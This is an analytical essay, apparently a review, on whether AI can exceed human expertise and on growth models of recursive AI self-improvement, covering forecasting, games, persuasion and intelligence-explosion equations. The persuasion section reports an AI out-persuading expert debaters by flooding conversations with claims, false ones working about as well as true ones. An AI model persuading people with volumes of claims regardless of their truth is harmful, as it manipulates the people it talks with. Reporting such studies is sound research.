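Sotala wanted to know how far it is possible to surpass human experts, and looked at two parts of expertise, pattern recognition and mental simulation. Pattern recognition lets an expert see at once what kind of situation they are in. Sotala retells Klein's story of a fire lieutenant who ordered his crew out of a house because the fire felt wrong. It was too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire, and water had little effect on it. The floor collapsed just after they left, because the main fire was in a basement that he didn't know existed. Experts use mental simulation to work out what might happen when they don't recognize a situation.

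The best evidence on simulation comes from a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, on which lower is better. A forecaster who gives probability p to something that then happens scores

2 × (1 − p)²

so someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.5. After a year, the best participants, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others scored 0.37. These are the scores people would get by always giving the right answer a probability of 65 percent and 57 percent. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07, which corresponds to 81 percent.

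Superforecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than other participants about events 100 days away. Some of them spent only a few hours a day on a large number of questions, so Sotala infers that they probably didn't consider far more factors than other participants. If a few more factors can help this much, an AI that could handle many more might do far better. It could also investigate several parts of a question at once, as teams of forecasters do, but without repeating the background reading that each team member has to do.

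This is a reasonable guess, but the tournament didn't test it. Superforecasters may have done better because they practiced more or were more careful with probabilities, and Sotala accepts that the size of an AI's advantage is unclear. There may also have been little room for improvement. A perfect score is 0, so nobody could have beaten the superforecasters' 0.07 by more than 0.07 on those questions, and some of the remaining error was probably irreducible. For events three to five years away, human accuracy falls toward chance, and we can't tell from human scores whether an AI could do much better or no better at all.

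On pattern recognition, Sotala argues that whether a field is predictable depends partly on who is predicting it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories. The 2016 draft also describes a study in which software using people's Facebook likes assessed their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends did. The likes were already available, but no person could have compared enough of them to find the patterns. So when experts do badly in some field, we can't assume that the information they need is missing.

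The draft concludes that limits on prediction don't put much of an upper bound on what AI could do. This relies partly on the argument that there is nothing special about the human level of intelligence. Sotala also considers the possibility that the benefits of intelligence had been shrinking all along but were still large enough for evolution to favor more of it. If so, there might be no sudden barrier above us, but each further step could bring less benefit than the one before. The revised paper's more cautious abstract claims only that AI could probably still "substantially improve on human intelligence." Neither version estimates how large the improvement could be.

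### Why statistics about people can't settle the question

The draft also argues that more intelligence keeps helping even at the top of the human range. It cites the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented Americans. Among people in the top 1 percent of ability, 3.8 percent of the lowest quarter had earned a patent, compared with 7.5 percent of the highest quarter. For tenure at a top-50 US university, the figures were 0.4 percent for the lowest quarter and 3 percent for the highest.

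These results are good evidence that the benefits of ability continue to the top of the human range. They are weaker evidence of how large the benefits are, because people compete for patents and professorships, and a slightly better candidate can win every time. The study covers only humans, so it can't show what happens above the human range.

IQ scores have a similar problem. Psychologists set the average at 100 and one standard deviation at 15 points. On the usual bell curve, about one person in 80 billion would have an IQ of 200 or more, and 80 billion is about ten times the number of people alive today. The scale ranks people against each other, so it has no clear meaning for a system far outside the human range.

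Sometimes statisticians can estimate the limit of a population from its best members. In 2008, John Einmahl and Jan Magnus did this for athletics. They used extreme-value theory, which looks at how quickly results thin out near the top. Among runners faster than some high speed u, the share who beat it by more than x is roughly

(1 + γ × x / σ)^(−1/γ)

where σ describes how spread out the top speeds are and γ describes how quickly they thin out. If γ is negative, the share reaches zero at x = −σ/γ, and no runner in that population can go any faster.

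For illustration, suppose that u is 10 meters per second, σ is 0.075 and γ is −0.1. About 24 percent of the runners who beat 10 seconds for 100 meters would also beat 9.90, but only 0.6 percent would beat 9.71. The share reaches zero at 10.75 meters per second, or 9.30 seconds.

Einmahl and Magnus estimated a limit of 9.29 seconds for men in the 100 meters, only 3 percent faster than the record of 9.58 that Usain Bolt set in 2009. Einmahl and Sander Smeets later used a different set of times and got 9.51. Even an exact figure would apply only to human runners. In 2012 a cheetah called Sarah ran 100 meters in 5.95 seconds, and the fastest dragsters cover that distance from a standing start in about two. Einmahl and Magnus could not have predicted either time from their data, because it covered only humans.

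The AI Futures Project also draws an analogy with running, saying that to assume the best humans are at the limit of forecasting is like seeing someone run 25 miles per hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. Part of its argument is that greater geniuses keep overtaking the old ones. Running shows that this pattern can end, since the fastest men may already be within a few percent of the human limit. But the main point still holds, because runners are limited by the human body and vehicles aren't. Even if we could calculate a limit for forecasters in the same way, we would still need to know whether it came from their brains or from the events they were predicting.

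### Could people understand anything a machine can?

Some philosophers claim that human minds are universal, which would mean that machines can't be very different from us. The physicist David Deutsch argues for this view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), relying partly on computer science and calling people "universal explainers".

1. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory.
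2. The laws of physics allow such a computer to simulate any physical process, including whatever happens in a mind.
3. A person with enough time and paper can follow the steps of any program.
4. So an AI could differ from us only in speed and memory, and we can increase our own with better tools.

DragonGod, a user of the forum LessWrong, defends a similar view. Chimpanzees will never solve many problems that people can, but DragonGod doubts that the same gap would separate people from any AI. DragonGod argues that once a mind is universal, there is no higher level to reach. If a concept is too large for our working memory, we can write it down.

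Step 3 is true, but it doesn't show that the person would understand what the program is doing. Someone could work through every one of Deep Blue's calculations without learning anything about chess. The work would also take a very long time, because a language model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion calculations to produce one token. A person who did one every ten seconds, without sleeping, would finish that token after about 63,000 years.

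If Deutsch replies that people understand things by creating explanations, which is more than following a program, then computational universality no longer supports his conclusion. He needs a separate argument that humans can create every explanation. In the discussion with DragonGod, one commenter points out that an ant's brain may also count as a universal computer. DragonGod agrees, and says that universal learning depends on the software the brain runs. Another commenter asks what IQ a person needs to be a universal learner. If someone with an IQ of 120 is one and someone with an IQ of 90 isn't, we need to know what difference between them explains this. If universality is a matter of degree, a mind more universal than ours may be possible.

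We can't easily settle this by looking for ideas that humans can't understand, since we wouldn't recognize them. Progress in science is some evidence for Deutsch's view, because people have come to understand things that evolution didn't prepare them for, such as quantum mechanics. But we'd see the same progress if some ideas were beyond us and we hadn't noticed them yet.

Even if Deutsch is right, speed and copying could still make a huge difference. Suppose developers ran a million copies of an AI that is no better than a good human researcher but works 20 times as fast. Together, the copies would do 20 million researcher-years of work every year. UNESCO counted about 9 million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018. Vinge's term for this would be weak superhumanity, but people would find it very hard to keep up. DragonGod accepts that an AI able to pursue many lines of thought at once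 might solve in a reasonable time problems that would take human scientists centuries.

Copies would be less useful if they all made the same mistakes. Suppose n copies each estimate some quantity, and the error of each has variance v. If any two errors have correlation c, the variance of the average is

v × (c + (1 − c)/n)

Averaging the answers of a million copies of a machine would make the typical error a thousand times smaller if their errors were independent, but only about 11 percent smaller if their errors had a correlation of 0.8. Copies are much more useful when they divide up the work, for example by each testing a different drug molecule on a computer, though they would still have to wait for any experiment that takes a year.

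### If intelligence isn't one scale

So far we have compared people and machines one ability at a time, which some philosophers think is the only sensible way. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, by how well a system achieves goals in different environments, but they see no objective way to decide how much each goal or environment should count. Equally reasonable formulas could therefore give the same system very different overall scores.

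Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses are unlike ours. An image classifier can recognize objects in a huge range of photographs but confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle after a change to the image that no person would notice. They compare such mistakes to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that people are stupid, and so reject the common criticism that the mistakes prove the system isn't intelligent. A high score on an IQ test would be equally poor evidence that a system is good at everything else.

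The AI Futures Project replies to arguments of this kind with a comparison to the size of a jumbo jet. The idea comes from *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues that uses the usual objections to superintelligence to "prove" that no machine could be larger than a human. One of its objections is that if we measure size by weight, we have to ask whether a hot-air balloon has negative size. The AI Futures Project accepts that nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but thinks Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew.

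A jumbo jet is clearly bigger than a person because it is longer, taller, wider and heavier, so it ranks higher however we weight those measures. The weights matter only when each side is ahead on some measures. The size analogy therefore works if future AI beats people at everything, and it nearly works if the exceptions are few and unimportant. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect more exceptions than that, because they think AI will probably keep some weaknesses as long as its design differs from ours, even if it becomes extremely capable across a wide range of tasks.

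This argument gives good reason to expect an uneven pattern, but it doesn't show that the weak spots will stay below the human level. An AI could be a thousand times better than people at some tasks and only twice as good at others. Developers can also work on the weaknesses that matter most, for instance by giving a language model a calculator.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to talk about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. If AI is one of those tools, human ability will rise too. This helps explain why they give less weight to the limits of the unaided brain than Sotala does. Pen and paper already extend our memory, and software can run simulations that no one could keep in their head.

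Tools let people achieve more, but they don't guarantee that people will remain useful. For some years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a strong player working with a chess program could beat the same program playing alone. Today's programs are so strong that a human partner usually adds little, and overruling the program is more likely to worsen its play than to improve it.

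## Claimed ceilings that have since been tested

At a press conference in Paris in January 1988, someone asked Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. He replied, "No way." Ten months later, a program called Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a grandmaster and former contender for the world title. Its successor, Deep Blue, beat Kasparov in 1997.

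Kasparov had predicted only what machines wouldn't do by a certain date, so one game was enough to refute him. People have also claimed that humans are close to the best possible performance at some task. Losing a match doesn't refute that claim, because a program could win every game while playing only slightly better than its opponent. To test it, we need to estimate how good the best possible performance would be.

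### Chess and checkers

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. The weaker player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where D is the difference and a draw counts as half a point. The highest official rating any person has reached is 2882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. Lists that rank chess programs give the strongest ones more than 3,600. If the two scales matched, a gap of 750 points would mean that Carlsen could expect about 1.3 points from 100 games. They match only roughly, because programs earn their ratings mostly by playing other programs.

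In the early 2010s, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan estimated that a perfect chess player would have a rating of about 3,600. He used a chess program to measure how much the average move worsens a player's position, found that this loss shrinks as ratings rise, and extended the trend to zero loss. The best programs now have listed ratings above his figure. Nothing can play better than perfectly, so either the programs' ratings are on a different scale from his or the trend doesn't continue as he assumed. His work was careful and used a lot of data, but it extended a pattern in human play well beyond the level of any human.

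Today's chess programs may be close to perfect when they start from the normal position. They draw against each other so often that tournament organizers start them from lopsided positions to get some wins. The best humans are much further from perfect play. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander measures this gap by handicaps. He writes that when programs first overtook the champions, a head start of one pawn put people back in front, but that programs can now give away about 2.4 pawns. The figure is rough, since he says he knows nothing about chess.

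In checkers, by contrast, the best human was close to the ceiling. Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved in 2007 that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Marion Tinsley, the champion for much of the second half of the 20th century, lost only about seven games in 45 years, so even a perfect player would have had trouble beating him. In 1992 he played 39 games against Schaeffer's program Chinook, winning four, losing two and drawing 33.

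### Go

In a handicap game of Go, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. Professionals used to ask each other how many stones they would need to beat God, and a common answer was three or four. According to one story, the Japanese champion Fujisawa Shuko said that if God knew 100 things about Go, he knew about six.

Professional players were much less modest about their chances against machines. Before his match against AlphaGo in March 2016, Lee Sedol expected to win 5–0 or 4–1, but he lost 4–1. In January 2018, Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone handicap against Tencent's program Fine Art and lost. Lee took the same handicap in two games against a Korean program in 2019 and won one of them. These are only a few games, but they fit the old estimate of three or four stones fairly well. The professionals had a reasonable idea of how much better Go could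 be played, but they were wrong about how soon a machine would do it.

Two stones is probably a minimum for the gap between the best humans and perfect play, because the programs have faults. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games by slowly surrounding a large group of its stones, which a good human player would have noticed. Other researchers had found this strategy by training a program to look for weaknesses.

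Human Go players also had room to improve. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) used a superhuman program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their moves rose significantly after programs became better than people. Part of the reason may be that players tried more moves that nobody had played before. The players had better examples to learn from but the same brains, so their earlier level can't have been the limit of what a human brain can do at Go.

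It is harder to say how much the professionals' understanding improved, because a player who memorizes the opening a program plays most often will get high grades from a similar program without knowing why the moves are good. Sukwoong Choi and his colleagues, who studied a shorter period, found the largest gains early in the game, where memorizing helps most. The professionals are still weaker than the programs they learned from.

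### Telling irreducible error from mistakes

Go and chess involve no chance and no hidden information, so a perfect way to play exists even if nobody knows it. Elections involve both. On the afternoon of the US midterm elections in November 2026, the betting markets Kalshi and Polymarket gave Darline Graham, a Republican, a 70 percent chance of winning a Senate seat in South Carolina. *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) lists her defeat as one of the surprises. Her loss doesn't show whether the traders made a mistake, because even if 70 percent was the best estimate anyone could have made from the available information, she would still have had a 30 percent chance of losing.

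We can separate the two possibilities with a little algebra. Suppose the best possible estimate is q and a forecaster says f. On the Brier score used in Tetlock's tournament, where lower is better, the forecaster's average score on questions like this one will be

2 × q × (1 − q) + 2 × (f − q)²

The first part is the irreducible error, which is the same for everyone with that information. The second is the forecaster's own mistake. If q is 70 percent, a perfect forecaster averages 0.42, and one who always says 60 percent averages 0.44. An error of 10 percentage points therefore makes the score only about 5 percent worse than the best possible. Two forecasters may have nearly the same score even when one knows noticeably more than the other.

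In practice, nobody knows q, so we see only the total error. If a new forecaster with the same information scores better than everyone else over many questions, some of the others' error was reducible. If nobody scores better, the remaining error may be irreducible, or nobody may have found the right method yet, so a tournament can disprove a claimed limit on forecasting but can't confirm it.

### Have machines overtaken human forecasters?

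In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events. They added that it was unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration (giving probabilities that don't match how often things happen).

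Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of "bots", AI systems that research a question and produce a probability without human help. A score of zero means the two teams were equally accurate. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20, well behind the professionals. In the next such contest, which ran from January to April 2026, they scored −1.25 over 99 questions, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which is too close to show which team was better. The ten professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

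This is the closest anyone has come to testing the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, though it isn't an exact match. Metaculus formed each team by combining its members' separate forecasts, usually by taking the median, so the contest doesn't show how well people do when they argue a question through. The questions also covered far more than geopolitics, including how many cars Tesla would deliver. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot.

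On September 5, 2026, a bot won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in the seasonal forecasting contest, which is open to anyone. Bots also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. Hundreds of people entered, but few may have been serious rivals. *AI forecasting in 2026* shows that in the summer 2025 Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th out of 551, and also 37th among the 51 who had answered most of the questions, so everyone who beat it was in that smaller group. The human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world, and the questions cover only about the next four months.

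The third comparison comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasts. Its organizers reported in July 2026, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But they last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so they have to estimate how those people would do on today's questions. Warren Hatch points out in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the newer systems and the superforecasters have answered none of the same questions. Hatch has an interest in the answer because his company, Good Judgment, sells superforecasters' predictions, but he is right about the test. The organizers plan to collect new human forecasts in the fall of 2026.

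Some ForecastBench questions come from betting markets, and the systems can see the market price, so a system could do well on these questions by copying the price. *The copier line* compared 527 entries with the market prices. After correction for multiple comparisons, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none were significantly better.

A system can match the market without reaching the limit, though. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was less accurate than the market on heavily traded questions, but combining its forecasts with the market's gave more accurate forecasts than the market alone. If market prices had already reflected everything anyone could know, adding a weaker forecast could only have made them worse. Unless the improvement was luck, some of the market's error must therefore have been reducible.

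Taken literally, the April 2025 prediction has held so far, because bots have matched a team of trained people but not outperformed them. But Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for the prediction, that people are already close to the limit, looks weaker than it did. If they are right about the limit, the bots should soon stop improving at about the level of the best people. Alexander puts the chance of this at about 30 percent and thinks AI is more likely to go far beyond that level.

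But his idea of "far beyond" is modest. He puts forecasters on a scale where an average person scores 0, professionals about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He guesses the ceiling for AI by supposing that its lead over people matches some earlier advance, such as the lead of betting markets over simple statistical formulas. His three comparisons give ceilings of 56, 65 and 85. If the market gives a 50 percent chance to an event that will happen, the best possible AI would then give it a probability of 54, 56 or 62 percent on average. He calls these figures napkin math. No measurement supports the assumption behind them, but they show that a system could be clearly better than any human forecaster and still be unsure about most things.

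People may keep an advantage at other kinds of forecast. Bots have not existed long enough to be tested on questions that take years to resolve. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, researchers think AI is still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

### Can machines out-persuade people?

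Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". The self-interest condition matters because they had criticized an earlier experiment, which measured whether an AI could get people to give a £20 bonus to charity, on the grounds that people often give to charity without persuasion.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran the largest comparison of AI and human persuasion so far, with 18,978 conversations. In most of them, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

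The human persuaders included the winners of a tournament with 1,154 entrants, fundraisers who had each held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some then had eight hours of coaching, in which they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

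| Persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row comes from a separate analysis, which put the AI's lead over the debaters before coaching at 6.0 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately, and none was as large as the AI's.

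Hackenburg and colleagues tested why the AI won. It wrote about 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI had to write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under these limits it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones.

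In a final experiment, the AI and 18 fundraisers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe this as a real but low-stakes decision. The experiment can't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because it closely resembles the £20 test they had rejected and nobody in it had to do anything that would seriously harm them.

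The effects also faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had disappeared for both.

The study does count against Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, which was that people are already near the limit in persuasion and that human slowness matters in few real tasks. In these conversations people were not near the limit, and speed seems to explain most of the difference. But the researchers stopped the debaters from pasting in prepared text, to keep them from using AI. A team with a library of ready-made answers would have the kind of simple tool that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, and might close much of the gap.

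### Predicting how children's lives turn out

A claimed limit has lasted better in sociology. In 2020, Matthew Salganik and his colleagues published the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, which used data on 4,242 American families with a child born around 2000. Researchers had collected nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family by the time the child was nine. The organizers asked 160 teams to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They kept some of the answers secret and used them to score the predictions by

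R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of guessing the average)

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and guessing the average for everyone scores 0.

The best entries scored only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Many teams used complex machine-learning methods, but these did only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables, including the mother's education. The 160 teams' predictions were also closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, and all the teams missed the same unexpected results.

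Some of the error was surely unavoidable with that data, because nothing recorded by age nine could show that a parent's employer would close four years later. But the teams had the answers for only about 2,100 families, very few for learning how 13,000 variables are related. Ian Lundberg and his colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families and found reasons for both kinds of error, including important facts that the survey hadn't covered.

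Researchers in Denmark have since had more success with much more data. In 2023, Germans Savcisens and his colleagues trained a model called life2vec on the health and employment records of millions of people. It predicted which adults would die within four years better than the other methods they tried. This suggests that the low scores of 2020 reflect the limit of one dataset rather than a limit on predicting people's lives. It doesn't overturn the challenge's result, because life2vec predicted a different outcome from different information.

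### Why some claims failed and others lasted

In chess and Go, people were limited by how many positions they could examine and how many games they could play in a lifetime. Machines didn't share those limits, and they could practice against themselves because programmers could write down all the rules and every game ended with a clear result. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the information needed for accurate predictions was missing, and faster computers couldn't supply it. In checkers, the best human player had almost no room to improve.

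This suggests a way to examine a claimed ceiling before a machine has tested it: check whether people do better with more time, or only with more information. If time helps, a faster machine will probably beat them. Hackenburg and colleagues ran this test in reverse when they slowed the AI down. Both time and information seem to limit forecasting. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI company, reports that AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. One of the company's bots read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. Such speed should help until the system has read everything relevant, and after that only new information would.

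We should be careful about counting how many claimed ceilings have proved wrong, because people retell failed predictions, such as Kasparov's "No way", more often than correct predictions that nothing would happen. Suppose experts make 100 claims about what machines will never do, and half are right. If people still repeat 40 of the wrong claims years later but only 5 of the right ones, 89 percent of the remembered claims will be wrong.

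Optimistic predictions have failed too. In 1958, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. A skeptic who said it would take more than 30 years would have been right about the timing, but that wouldn't count as a ceiling that held, because computers did eventually get there.

The claims that get tested are also not typical. Researchers chose chess and Go partly because games are quick to play and easy to score, and the same features helped machines win. A claim that nobody can predict elections ten years ahead takes at least ten years to test once and hundreds of elections to test well, so it could go unrefuted for a long time even if it is false.

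## What growth models can say about where self-improvement stops

Nobody can yet observe AI self-improvement from start to finish, so some researchers model it with equations economists developed to study technological progress. These models help explain what would make AI research speed up or slow down, but they are much less useful for predicting where self-improvement would stop.

### The standard growth equation

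The usual model is

dA/dt = k × A^r

where A is some measure of AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r describes how much current capability helps with further improvement. If r is 0, better AI doesn't help at all, and A rises in a straight line. If r is 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, which gives exponential growth.

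Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for twenty doublings (about a millionfold) | When A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 percent longer | 75 years | 2,470 years | Never |
| 0.9 | 7 percent longer | 14 years | 42 years | Never |
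| 1 | The same | 10 years | 20 years | Never |
| 1.1 | 7 percent shorter | 7.5 years | 11 years | After 15 years |
| 2 | Half as long | 2 years | 2 years | After 2 years |

When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that they add up to a finite total, and A becomes infinite on a definite date. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen. He takes it as a sign that the equation leaves out something that must become dominant before that date.

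When r is below 1, growth slows but never ends. Even at 0.5, A eventually passes a trillion. So no value of r produces a ceiling. Ord points out that the lack of a ceiling is only a by-product of using a simple power of A. A modeler can add a ceiling but can't derive its height from the equation.

### Where the exponent comes from

Many models of AI research start from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

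dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β is positive and accounts for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − β, which is below 1, so the percentage growth rate falls over time.

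This changes if AI can do the researchers' work. Suppose A measures how many AI researchers a given amount of computing power can run. Doubling A then doubles L as well, and the exponent becomes

r = 1 + λ − β

Growth now accelerates if λ is greater than β, because the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas.

Ord notes that this model describes a growing workforce rather than growing intelligence. A could rise a thousandfold while each AI researcher stayed as clever as the first. He considers the model something of a lower bound on how explosive progress might be, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But the model has no variable for how intelligent the final system would be.

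Economists often report the ratio λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when r is. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists four earlier estimates, from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. It is based on the growth rates of AI models' efficiency, which has been rising about 2.5-fold a year, and of the research staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year.

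Tadepalli adds a second condition, that the share of research tasks only people can do must also shrink quickly enough. Otherwise, those tasks will limit the pace of research even as AI gets cheaper at the tasks it can already do. His estimate is 3.45, well above the threshold, but the interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49 percent of his simulations. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs.

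### Growth that is very fast but never infinite

The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers have to finish one system before it can help them build the next. Ord calls the length of each round the "generation time" and shows that it matters more than the size of each improvement.

Suppose r is 2, k is 1 and A starts at 1. In the continuous model, A becomes infinite after one year. Suppose instead that each round takes a year and adds A² to A. A is then 2 after one year, followed by 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. This is faster than any exponential, but A is finite on every date. A stays finite under any rule with a fixed generation time if each round adds a finite amount, because only a finite number of rounds can happen by any date.

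A can become infinite only if the rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how this might happen with AI researchers that run on computers and work to make computers faster. If their first doubling of speed takes two years, the next will take one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so that all the doublings are over within four years. Ord proves that the improvements don't need to get bigger, since adding the same amount each round would be enough if the rounds shortened fast enough.

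He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but he expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth in an explosion would speed up as AI took over the work from people, settle into a very fast exponential once the generation time reached its minimum, and later level off. The minimum generation time limits how fast capability can rise but doesn't determine the level at which it stops rising.

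These results also make rapid growth harder to interpret, because even a rising growth rate need not take a measure of capability to infinity by any date. If the measure grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure would still be finite on every future date.

### Looking for a ceiling in early data

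Whether growth ever becomes infinite depends on the whole relationship between A and its rate of improvement, including at levels nobody has reached. Returns could improve or run out later, so Ord thinks that measuring them over a finite stretch can't show whether an explosion is coming.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that acceleration at one time doesn't imply acceleration forever, because the strength of the feedback can change. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the feedback loop is amplifying itself. Capability could also rise quickly because companies are buying more chips.

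It is even harder to find a ceiling this way. The simplest equation that has one describes logistic growth:

dA/dt = k × A × (1 − A/K)

where K is the ceiling. The percentage growth rate is k × (1 − A/K), so it starts close to k and falls to zero as A approaches K. Suppose we watch A grow from 1 to 10. If the ceiling is 1,000, the growth rate at the end will be 1 percent lower than it would be with no ceiling. If the ceiling is 1,000,000, it will be 0.001 percent lower, and if there is no ceiling it won't have fallen at all. An error of 5 percent in measuring the growth rate would hide the difference between all three. Yet in the first case A can grow only another hundredfold, in the second it can grow another 100,000-fold, and in the third it never stops.

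We could reduce the error by taking more measurements. If each had an independent error of 5 percent, we would need about 250 at each end of the stretch to detect a ceiling of 1,000, and about 250 million at each end to detect a ceiling of 1,000,000. A single measurement with a 5 percent error has little chance of revealing the ceiling until A is at least a twentieth of the ceiling, a little over four doublings below it.

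With some other curves, we would have more warning of a ceiling. In Gompertz growth, which biologists use to describe tumors, the growth rate falls by the same amount with each doubling. If the ceiling were 1,000, the growth rate would fall by a third as A went from 1 to 10. But even when we can see progress slowing, we may be unable to tell whether it is approaching a ceiling. In the standard equation with r at 0.9, which has no ceiling, the growth rate falls by 21 percent as A goes from 1 to 10. It falls by the same percentage on a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of about 73,000, and along the way the two growth rates never differ by more than 1 percentage point.

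A growth curve can fit past data well and still predict the future badly, as happened with human population. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues found that estimates of world population going back about 2,000 years fitted a curve that became infinite in 2026. The growth rate peaked within a decade, and the world now has a little over 8 billion people. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses this case to warn against projecting fast growth forward, and cites a United Nations projection that population will flatten out at around 11 billion by 2100. But a slowdown doesn't necessarily reveal a ceiling either. Population growth slowed mainly because families chose to have fewer children, so the slowdown doesn't show how many people the Earth could feed.

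### The same progress on different scales

The shape of a growth curve also depends on the units. Suppose a chess program gains 100 Elo points a year and plays an opponent that started as its equal and never improves. If we ignore draws, the program's record will look like this:

| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of beating the opponent | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50 percent |
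| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91 percent |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99 percent |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9 percent |

This program's progress is linear when measured in Elo points and exponential when measured in odds, while its share of games won rises quickly and then levels off. Ord explains that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio between two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Because r is 0 on the Elo scale and 1 on the odds scale, two careful researchers could report different values of r for the same progress.

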